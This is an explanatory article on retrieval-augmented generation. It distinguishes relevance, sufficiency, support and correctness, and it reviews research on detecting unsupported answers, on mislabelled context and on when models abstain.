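# Detecting answers that go beyond retrieved context: relevance, sufficiency and grounding checks in retrieval-augmented generation

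## What does it mean for an answer to go beyond its retrieved context?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, puts the best few into a language model's prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The passages in the prompt are the context, and the model is the generator. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Developers now use it in products such as customer-support bots that need a company's own files and legal assistants that need past cases.

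The generator can also use what it learned in training, called model memory here and parametric knowledge in the research literature. Retrieval-augmented generation does not prevent this. An answer goes beyond its context when any part of it does not follow from the retrieved passages, whether that part came from model memory, a guess or a misreading of the passages.

### From documents to an answer

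The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question, starting by cutting every document into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its document-search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. Cutting can lose information. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The company's name and the quarter were elsewhere in the filing.

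An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores each chunk by how close its vector is to the question's. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product of the two vectors, while many current services use the cosine of the angle between them. Embeddings can fail to distinguish exact strings, so a search for "Error code TS-999" may return general material on error codes. Many systems therefore also run BM25, an older ranking formula based on matching words, and merge the two rankings.

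The system then keeps only some of the passages it found. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) describes a standard pipeline that retrieves about 200 candidate chunks and keeps about five. Anthropic took the top 150, had a second model rerank them against the question, and kept 20. The chosen passages must also fit in the space the prompt allows, and the answer can be lost at this step even after a good search. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one passage. It included only cases where the search had found every gold passage, meaning every passage that the dataset's annotators had marked as holding the answer or part of it. In 27% of these cases, the answer was lost while the system packed the prompt.

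Finally, the system combines the question and the remaining passages into one prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages, and the generator produces an answer.

No step in this sequence checks whether the retrieved chunks contain the answer. A keyword search can return nothing, but a vector search always returns something because some chunk is always nearest. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* warns developers that a query for *k* results returns *k* results, even if the query is nonsense or off topic. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), a proposal for shared search infrastructure, contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the page. A semantic search doesn't report a miss, even when better evidence lies outside its index.

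Microsoft and OpenAI both let developers set a minimum similarity score, which removes some irrelevant passages. This is only a partial remedy, because the score measures only closeness of meaning. In OpenAI's example, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one saying that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about a delicious moon cake scores 28%. A threshold of 30% removes the moon cake sentence but keeps the Armstrong one. If the index lacked the sentence with the date, the Armstrong sentence would rank first, and the generator would have to answer the question from a passage that doesn't contain the date.

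### Four relations, and one example

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use a small example that will serve throughout. The question is "When was Parasite's director born?" There are three passages:

- Passage 1: Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*.
- Passage 2: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
- Passage 3: *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

Passages 1 and 2 give the answer only together, since passage 1 has no date and passage 2 mentions no film. A search could most easily miss passage 2, because it doesn't contain the word "Parasite". If passage 3 replaces it, the context is still entirely about *Parasite* and its director but no longer includes the birth year.

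Describing what has gone wrong requires distinguishing four relations that people ordinarily conflate when they call an answer or a search "good".

| Relation | What it compares | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question and passage | The passage is about what the question is about |
| Sufficiency | Question and context | The context holds what a reader needs to derive a complete answer |
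| Support | Answer and context | What the answer states follows from the context |
| Correctness | Answer and world | The answer is true, whatever the context contains |

Support is also called grounding or faithfulness. Relevance and sufficiency do not depend on the answer, so a system can judge them before generating one. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, consider relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure". Their example is a question about the famous laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant to this question but does not mention the laboratory.

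Sufficiency does not guarantee truth either. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately allow a sufficient context to be wrong (the next section gives their formal definition). If passage 2 misprinted Bong's birth year as 1979, passages 1 and 2 would still be sufficient. The answer "1979" would be fully supported but false, and the true answer, "1969", would contradict the context.

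Supported answers can still be wrong. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted 16,800 answers about a simulated retail business by whether they were correct and whether they were supported. Of these, 42.0% were correct and supported, 24.7% were incorrect but supported, 32.4% were incorrect and unsupported, and only 0.9% were correct but unsupported. In that setting, about 37% of the answers that passed a check for support would have been wrong.

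### Four answers to one question

Now give the generator passages 1 and 3 only, and consider what it might write.

The model might write "1969", which is correct but unsupported. Anyone grading from an answer key would mark it right, but neither passage contains a birth year, so the year came from the model's training or a lucky guess.

The model might invent a year, such as "1972", which is both wrong and unsupported. The passages contain neither "1972" nor the previous answer, "1969", so a grounding classifier should flag both. A grounding classifier is any automatic check that reads a context and an answer and judges whether the context supports the answer. Flagging "1969" is therefore correct, though a user who knows the film may think it is a mistake.

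"Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*" is true and supported by the context, but it does not answer the question. A check that compares only the answer and the context will pass it, so detecting the fault requires comparing the answer with the question too.

Lastly, the generator might write "the documents do not say". This is abstention, which means declining to answer because the context does not support an answer. It is the right response here, but it would be over-abstention if the prompt included passages 1 and 2, because they contain the answer. Abstentions are hard to include in a count of supported claims, and *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for AI agents, reports them separately.

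Real answers tend to mix supported and unsupported claims. In "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in 1969", passage 1 supports one claim and nothing supports the other, but a single verdict on the whole sentence can't show which is which. For this reason, Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split an answer into its smallest separate claims before comparing them with the passages.

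### Details the context lacks, and details it contradicts

Unsupported content either adds something that the context does not contain or contradicts something that it does. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, call the first "baseless information" and the second "conflict". Suppose the generator, still given passages 1 and 3, writes that the director of *Parasite* was Park Chan-wook, born in 1963. The name conflicts with passage 1, and the year is baseless information.

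*RAGTruth* contains nearly 18,000 answers and other texts that six language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked each unsupported passage. One model was given material stating that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. It wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures, which conflicts with the source. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the proportion makes sense because a model filling a gap in its source has more chances to add information than to contradict it.

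Telling the two forms apart requires rules. Some of the restaurant records in *RAGTruth* had empty fields, and models often treated an empty field as a "no". Niu and colleagues counted this as baseless, since an empty field doesn't mean that the restaurant lacks the facility. The context can also be inconsistent. Jenkins and Cardei describe a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. Two revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625, which supports the claim, and 40,627, which refutes it.

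Older work on summarisation made much the same distinction in different terms. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Some writers in this field use "hallucination" to mean a false statement and others use it to mean an unsupported one, so "1969" is a hallucination only in the second sense.

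### Why ask for support when the answer is true?

Researchers differ on whether to object to an unsupported detail, such as "1969", when it is true. Lewis and colleagues counted such answers as a strength. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy text would have scored zero on those questions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise suggests that true additions from outside the source could improve a summary. Niu and colleagues were stricter and had their annotators mark true but unmentioned details as unsupported, with an extra tag so that developers with looser requirements could accept them.

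One argument for strictness is that a model's memory is incomplete. Training fixes its knowledge at a certain date, and companies keep their private records out of it. Memory was little help in the simulated shop that Choi and colleagues used, which no model could have read about in training. A third of the answers lacked support, and fewer than 3% of those were correct. Facts also change. United States law has required labels for nine food allergens only since 2023, when sesame joined the list, and a generator that learned the list from older text will confidently give the old number. Part of the appeal of RAG, as Lewis and colleagues presented it, was that people could update a system's knowledge by replacing its documents, which doesn't work if the generator answers from memory anyway.

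Readers usually cannot tell whether "1969" or "1972" is correct. A citation to passage 1 or 3 would be worse than none, since it would make an unsupported year look sourced. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), users of knowledge-heavy applications often care more about whether they can verify an answer than whether it is correct. Jenkins and Cardei have in mind a human reviewer who wants at least one trustworthy passage to inspect. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) considers clinical and legal summaries, where one unsupported sentence among many sound ones can mislead a reader who has no reason to doubt it.

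Still, not every application needs answers to be supported by the retrieved context. For film trivia, where the facts are public and stable and nobody will check the source, requiring support mostly deprives users of correct answers. In a hospital or a law office, an answer that nobody can trace to a source is of little use even when it is true.

### How to score a detector

Later sections use a handful of measures to report how well various checks work. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 200 are unsupported. It flags 250 answers, 150 of them correctly.

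*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct (150 of 250, or 60%). *Recall* is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags (150 of 200, or 75%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of supported answers that it wrongly flags (100 of 800, or 12.5%).

Precision depends heavily on how common unsupported answers are. A better generator might produce only 40 unsupported answers in 1,000. With the same recall and false alarm rate as before, the detector would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 120 supported answers, so its precision would fall to 20%.

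What the detector is looking for also matters. Joren and colleagues tested several ways of recognising *sufficient* contexts on 115 human-labelled examples. One was an entailment model, which checks whether a known answer follows from the context. It reached a precision of 0.938 and a recall of 0.726, so it was nearly always right when it classified a context as sufficient, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient ones.

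Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scores without a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random bad case a more suspect score than a random good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ordering gets 1. A detector that scores 0.75 orders three out of four such pairs correctly. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on the share of bad cases, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets. It does not measure how many false alarms a working system will raise, because that depends on the threshold its developers choose.

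## Why can relevant passages lack the answer?

A search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, but the answer may not resemble the question much. For example, "When was Parasite's director born?" contains neither the director's name nor a year, and the passage that gives the year, "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", doesn't mention the film. None of the three main ways to score relevance checks whether the needed fact is present.

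### How systems score relevance

BM25 adds up a weight for every word that the question and the passage share. For a word *w*, it adds

IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *kL*)

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The constant *k*, often 1.2, makes each repetition count for less than the one before. *L* corrects for length: it is 1 for a passage of average length and higher for longer ones. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures rarity. It is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of passages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word.

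Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 100 contain "Parasite" and 100,000 contain "born". The weights are then about 9.2 for "Parasite" and 2.3 for "born". Ignoring passage length and the very common word "was", passage 1 (Bong directed *Parasite*) and passage 3 (*Parasite* won an award) each score 9.2. Passage 2, the only one with the birth year, scores only 2.3 and ranks below both because "Parasite" is rarer than "born".

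Word matching also fails when a question and a passage use different words for the same thing. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, reports that embeddings handle such questions better. An embedding represents a text as a vector, and a passage is usually scored by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's. But one vector has to summarise the whole passage, and the answer may be only a small part of it. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, broke some of these scores down word by word and found that the answer contributed less than the name of the thing the question was about.

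They then ran controlled tests with pairs of documents built from annotated Wikipedia articles, using 250 questions per test. In one test, the first document opened with a sentence containing the answer and the second with a different sentence about the same subject. Most retrievers trained on human relevance labels scored the first document higher on average, so containing the answer does raise a document's score. But the same retrievers also scored a document higher if it was shorter, repeated the subject's name, spelled the name exactly as the question did or put the key sentence first. These effects were often stronger than the effect of the answer.

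The last test combined them. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", for example, one document repeated the game's title twice and added a sentence about its reviews. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher in a sentence with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The eight retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues compared ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. The researchers designed these documents to be hard, and a real collection would contain few like them, though a chunk that covers two topics is fairly similar.

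Rerankers read the question and the passage together, so they could in principle notice a missing fact, but most of them still estimate relevance. UPR, for example, uses a language model to estimate how probable the question is given the passage. A passage about *Parasite* makes a question about *Parasite* more probable whether or not the passage includes a birth date. Chen and colleagues tested such scores on six datasets, using pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient context. UPR ranked the sufficient context higher in 72% of pairs on average, where guessing would get 50%, but in only 54% on its worst dataset. A relevance model from the Self-RAG system averaged 75%. Relevance scores therefore carry some information about sufficiency, but are wrong too often for a system to rely on them alone.

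### What makes a context sufficient?

Joren and colleagues define sufficiency without mentioning relevance. A question *Q* with a context *C* has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". By "plausible" they mean that *A′* could answer the question, so if the question asks for a birthplace, *A′* has to be a location.

Checking whether context is sufficient does not require knowing the right answer, but checking entailment does. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. An entailment check takes a known answer *A* and tests whether the context establishes that *A* answers the question *Q*. Context that passes this check is also sufficient. Sufficient context can still fail it, because the context may lead to a different answer from the one in the answer key. The key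 may be wrong, or it may refer to one person while the passages describe another with the same name. A live system has no answer key, so it can run only the sufficiency check.

Even with an answer key, searching the context for the answer's exact words is an unreliable way to check whether the context is sufficient. When Joren and colleagues tried this on their 115 human-labelled examples, 13% of the contexts that contained the reference answer were insufficient. For example, a passage saying that *Midnight Cowboy* came out in 1969 contains the right string for the *Parasite* question but doesn't help answer it. The search also missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts.

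Multi-hop questions require combining several facts. Under the paper's definition, a reader may combine facts but may not invent the links between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the reader can conclude that Bob was born there too.

Context can be sufficient even when the question is ambiguous. For example, someone might ask what sport Mia plays when the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia the person meant.

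The third case concerns ambiguous contexts. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the context "Ali lives in Paris" counts as insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France.

### Difficulties with the definition

The Paris example doesn't fit the definition as written. France is a plausible answer given that Ali lives in Paris, so the context should count as sufficient. The remark adds the condition that the context must also rule out competing answers, without specifying how firmly. The train journey is enough because it makes France "almost certain", but many readers would be almost certain without it. Two careful annotators could reasonably label the shorter context differently.

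The definition counts a context as sufficient even if it is false, like the one that misprints Bong's birth year as 1979, because a system that cannot check the facts can still check whether the context contains an answer. Errors in a dataset's answer key also don't affect the label. However, a sufficiency check does not protect against a bad source.

Contradictory contexts are harder to classify. Joren and colleagues write that a context may be insufficient if its information is "incomplete, inconclusive, or contradictory", and Rashtchian and Juan state the same rule in their summary of the work. If one passage gives Bong's birth year as 1969 and another misprints it as 1979, the context is sufficient under the formal definition, because at least one plausible answer exists, but insufficient under the quoted rule. Oddly, that rule also means that a context with only the misprint is sufficient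 and becomes insufficient when a passage with the correct year is added.

Papers differ on whether conflicting evidence counts as insufficient. *SURE-RAG* (2026), which judges a draft answer against its evidence, labels unresolved conflicts "insufficient", along with missing steps, partial evidence and on-topic passages that lack the needed relation. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) treats conflict separately from sufficiency. Its method first breaks the question into requirements, which for the *Parasite* question are "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "When was that person born?" It then collects the facts stated in the passages, adds any fact whose prerequisites are all present, and repeats until it can add nothing more. The context is sufficient if the final set includes the answer. Passages 1 and 2 produce a set that includes the answer, 1969. With passages 1 and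 3, the second requirement remains unmet, and the system can report that the director's birth year is missing.

This procedure only adds facts, so an extra passage can never make a sufficient context insufficient. Under a separate, optional rule for conflicts, the system declines to answer if at least as many passages support a rival value, such as 1979, as support the chosen one. Keeping the two problems apart is useful because a missing fact calls for another search, whereas a conflict requires deciding which source to trust. The drawback is that the procedure needs a list of requirements, which in practice a language model writes from the question alone. Zhang and Sun's guarantee that the verdict is right holds only if that list is correct and the system has matched each passage to the right requirement.

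### Three kinds of gap

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways evidence can fall short, and these can overlap. The simplest is that the passages don't cover part of the question. For example, passages 1 and 3 identify the director of *Parasite* but contain nothing about a birth.

Word overlap with the question sometimes reveals that a needed passage is missing. Chen and colleagues took sets of passages from HotpotQA and replaced one needed passage in each with a distractor. The distractor usually shared fewer of the question's important words, so a simple word count could identify the complete set in 94% of pairs. This method relied on the passage with the least overlap in each set. When the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sets, one of the added passages usually had the least overlap in each, and the score fell to 51%, about chance.

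The passages can also cover every part of the question without answering it. If the question for passages 1 and 2 were "*Where* was Parasite's director born?", the context would identify the director and mention his birth, but it would give a year instead of a place. Word counts help little here because all the right words are present.

Researchers studied this second kind of gap before the term "retrieval-augmented generation" existed. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible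 wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, shortly afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues call the tempting but wrong phrase a "plausible answer", which is almost the opposite of how Joren and colleagues use the term. If "plausible" meant only "of the right type", every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 would have sufficient context, so Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context depends heavily on the words "given the information in C". When models or people gave a wrong answer to an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question, it matched the planted phrase about half the time. The best of the three models Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 on a measure of word overlap with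 the reference answers, against 89.5 for people.

The dataset also showed that a detector's score depends heavily on how researchers construct the insufficient contexts. Chen and colleagues found that counting the words shared by question and paragraph separated answerable questions from questions about unrelated paragraphs almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. The same count scored 0.573 on the unanswerable questions that the crowdworkers wrote. A detector that does well on irrelevant passages may therefore be unable to tell whether a relevant passage contains the answer.

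In the third kind of gap, the needed facts are spread over several passages, and no single passage is enough. Passages 1 and 2 together answer the original *Parasite* question. A check that grades passages one at a time could reject both, or it could accept passage 1 for naming the director even when passage 2 is missing. Comparison questions have the same structure. A reader needs both release dates to tell which of two films came out first, and having one date is about as useful as having neither. Zhang and Sun prove that a rule cannot reliably judge such cases using only the connections between facts, because those connections are the same whether both facts are needed or either one is enough.

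MuSiQue, a dataset by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), consists entirely of chained questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Trivedi and colleagues also made an unanswerable version of each question by picking one step at random and assembling 20 paragraphs that did not contain that step's answer. These paragraphs can still contain the final answer, "pound sterling", even when none of them places Giles in Belfast. In 1,796 of the pairs that Chen and colleagues took from MuSiQue, the sufficient and the insufficient context both contained the answer's exact words.

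Better retrieval can't always supply a missing answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by cause. Some had no answer because the search missed an article that contained it, and some needed several facts combined. Others were too vague to interpret or rested on a false assumption, so no passage could have answered them as asked.

### How common is insufficient context?

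Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge whether each context in three standard datasets was sufficient to answer its question. It judged 77.4% of the contexts in FreshQA sufficient, which is unsurprising because people had chosen the web pages for each question by hand. The share was 44% in HotpotQA, where the context was the top five passages from a search, and 44.6% in MuSiQue.

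The MuSiQue figure is hard to reconcile with how the dataset was made. Joren and colleagues used only the answerable questions, and Trivedi and colleagues had put every supporting paragraph into the context of each of those. Human performance also makes it very unlikely that more than half of the contexts lacked the answer. When three annotators answered each of 125 such questions, their most common answers scored 78.0 for word overlap with the reference answers, and their choices of supporting paragraphs scored 93.9. In a separate check of 50 examples from the full dataset, one of the researchers agreed with the label "answerable" or "unanswerable" 45 times.

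The most likely explanation is that the model was too strict. Its 93% accuracy was measured on the 115 human-labelled examples, none of which came from MuSiQue. Chained questions may also depend on small steps that the paragraphs leave unstated, such as which country a town is in, and a strict model would count each of these as missing information. Other automatic judges err in this direction too. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) labelled 31.6% of sufficient HotpotQA contexts insufficient, but only 6.4% of insufficient ones sufficient. The 55.4% figure is therefore better read as the share of contexts that one model labelled insufficient than as the share that lacked the answer.

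Joren and colleagues also varied how much of each context the model saw. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of sufficient contexts, and raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. The number of retrieved passages was fixed, at five passages for HotpotQA and 20 paragraphs for MuSiQue, so a higher limit only reduced how much was cut off the end. These results therefore don't show whether retrieving more passages would help.

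### Contexts without gold passages can still hold the answer

Labelling every context by hand is expensive, so researchers often rely on the gold passages that most retrieval datasets already mark for each question. If a system retrieves none of them, researchers label its context insufficient and treat declining to answer as the correct response. This can cause the opposite error to assuming that relevant passages are sufficient. A context without gold passages may still contain the answer, because gold labels record only where the annotators found one.

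Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often the shortcut fails. They ran four retrievers on 858 questions from 211 conversations in RECOR, a dataset covering 11 subjects from medicine to robotics. The weakest retriever ran BM25 on only the latest question. The next added the conversation so far, the third merged BM25 searches for three rewritten versions of the question, and the strongest added an embedding model. For each question, they took the top five documents and had a language model, phi-4, answer yes, partly or no to whether these supported the core of the reference answer.

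| Retriever | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | No-gold contexts that hold the answer | Precision of "no gold" (phi-4) | Precision of "no gold" (blind audit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question | 0.18 | 28% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BM25, with conversation | 0.44 | 45% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Merged searches | 0.55 | 68% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Merged searches plus embeddings | 0.59 | 72% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Ranking quality here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a retriever places gold documents near the top. Precision is the share of contexts without gold documents that were insufficient, excluding partial cases. Treating every context without gold documents as insufficient was right about two times in three with the weakest retriever and one time in ten with the strongest.

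Part of the decline occurs because a good retriever rarely returns an insufficient context (phi-4 labeled 386 contexts insufficient with the weakest retriever and 42 with the strongest), so mistaken "insufficient" labels soon outnumber correct ones. But the shortcut also became worse at distinguishing sufficient contexts from insufficient ones. The gap between the share of insufficient contexts it caught and the share of sufficient ones it wrongly flagged shrank from 0.52 to 0.15.

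The answers mostly came from documents closely related to the gold ones. For example, one person asked why glucose meters respond only to glucose and not to other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contained the same passage word for word, but the dataset listed the retrieved one as a negative example. For the merged searches, the answer in 41% of the mislabelled contexts came from a document that the dataset's makers had collected as a *wrong* answer to the same question. In another 14%, the answer came from a near-copy of a gold document, and in 19% it came from the gold document for a different question in the conversation.

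Kochergin and Konovalov checked in several ways whether phi-4 was accepting documents just for being on the right topic. In a blind audit, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 contexts without being told which retriever had produced them or whether they included gold documents, and a third run settled disagreements. The audit's precision figures are higher than phi-4's for the stronger retrievers, but they fall in the same way. Of the documents from unrelated conversations, phi-4 accepted only 4.1%. Among contexts originally labelled insufficient, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 judged the context sufficient, and 23% to 30% when phi-4 judged it insufficient. With no documents, it answered 1% correctly.

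These judges were language models that could see the reference answer, and they agreed with one another only moderately on individual contexts. The downward trend is therefore more certain than any single figure in the table. The trend was less steep on MTRAG, a set of conversations for which human annotators had marked the relevant passages. Precision on MTRAG fell from 0.72 with the weakest retriever to 0.50 with the strongest.

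The faulty label can also make the wrong detector look best. Kochergin and Konovalov compared two ways of recognising an insufficient context. One used only the search engine's score for its top result. The other had a language model read the documents and estimate the probability that they answered the question. Under the gold-based label, the search score did better for BM25 with the conversation included, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.63 for the best reading model. When they labelled the contexts by content instead, a reading model did better with every retriever, though its lead was not statistically significant for the two strongest retrievers. The reversal makes sense because the gold-based label records whether the search found particular documents, which the search score predicts well.

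The choice of label changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report. It could also affect published results. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on real search results by pairing a context that contained all the gold passages with one missing at least one of them. They counted the second context as worse, but in some pairs it may have held the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging the content of every retrieved context with models from more than one family, after testing each judge on documents from unrelated conversations. The test is needed because some judges do badly on it. One of the small models they tried accepted 31% of the unrelated contexts as sufficient.

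## What do models do when the passages fall short?

A generator with insufficient context should decline to answer, or at least identify which part of the question it cannot answer, but models often do neither. How often they fail depends on the instructions, what information is missing, and how closely the passages seem to address the question.

### The 2024 experiments

Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B on FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They prompted each model to answer only from the search results, explain its answer and finish with "The answer is:". The prompt did not mention declining to answer. Another language model then compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it correct, abstained or wrong. A lucky guess counted as correct because the labels did not depend on whether the search results supported the answer.

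The larger models declined to answer less often with retrieved passages than without them. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, according to Rashtchian and Juan.

The abstention rates with and without passages probably cover different sets of questions. With passages, Claude answered more than half of the questions in each dataset correctly, so it cannot have abstained on 52% of them. The 52% must cover only the questions with insufficient context, while the 84.1% seems to cover all of them. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, which includes many questions about facts that change over time, and a model without current information has good reason to decline those. Passages also didn't always reduce abstention. Mistral 7B,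 a smaller model, abstained less with passages on MuSiQue (11.8%, down from 29.8%) but slightly more on HotpotQA (9.2%, up from 7.6%).

Results on the 115 human-labelled examples are easier to interpret, because people had decided which contexts were sufficient. The models responded to the 52 insufficient ones as follows:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 62% | 23% |
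| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 56% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 54% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 50% | 10% |

When the context was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time, but three of the five gave a wrong answer in more than a third of cases. Models also made errors on the 63 examples with sufficient context, where Claude was wrong 3.2% of the time and declined 11.1% of the time, while Gemma was wrong 25.4% of the time.

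### Correct answers from insufficient contexts

On the three larger datasets, the automatic judge labelled many contexts insufficient, yet the leading models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think model memory explains most of this, since the models could answer many of the questions with no passages. When they removed those questions, some correct answers remained, so they read examples to find other causes.

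Some questions have answers that are easy to guess. A model has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, and a similar chance when asked which of two bands has more members.

In multi-hop questions, the model can supply a fact missing from the passages. One question identifies an actress by her role in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the cast of her film but not their television roles, so the model has to remember who played whom. A model with passages 1 and 3 from the *Parasite* example could learn the director's name from the context and recall the birth year from training. Sometimes the model can infer the missing fact instead of recalling it, such as by guessing from the title that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

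Other questions are ambiguous, and the model happens to choose the intended reading. One asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*, which had many cast members. Others require a lot of work, such as comparing several lists to count the cyclists who won three particular races in the same year. It is debatable whether the context for these questions is insufficient, since a patient reader might find the answer in it.

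Finally, the judges made mistakes about the context or the answer. Joren and colleagues did not count how often each cause applied, but mistakes about the context may be common. On the human-labelled examples, the same leading models answered only 10% to 23% of the insufficient cases correctly. The questions differ, so mislabelling may not explain the whole gap. However, GPT-4o's highest score on contexts labelled insufficient, 61.4%, was on MuSiQue, where the automatic judge was probably much too strict.

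### Retrieval can also raise abstention

Newer results contradict the 2024 pattern. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Their search index contained the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that these pages could answer and 300 about features that only later pages described.

One of the 300 questions is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B replied, correctly, that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because an item missing from old documents may exist now.

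The next table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained. In the last column, the model could ask for up to two more rounds of searching.

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Further searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
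| Qwen3.5 27B, with thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Mean of all 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations (each one model with its thinking mode on or off) and significantly lowered it in none. Most models still attempted more than 95% of the answerable questions, so they were not declining everything.

The 2024 finding that retrieval makes models less willing to decline therefore does not hold as a general rule for newer models. Improvements in models probably don't explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, shows the same rise as the newer ones, and release date had no significant association with correct abstention across the 27 models.

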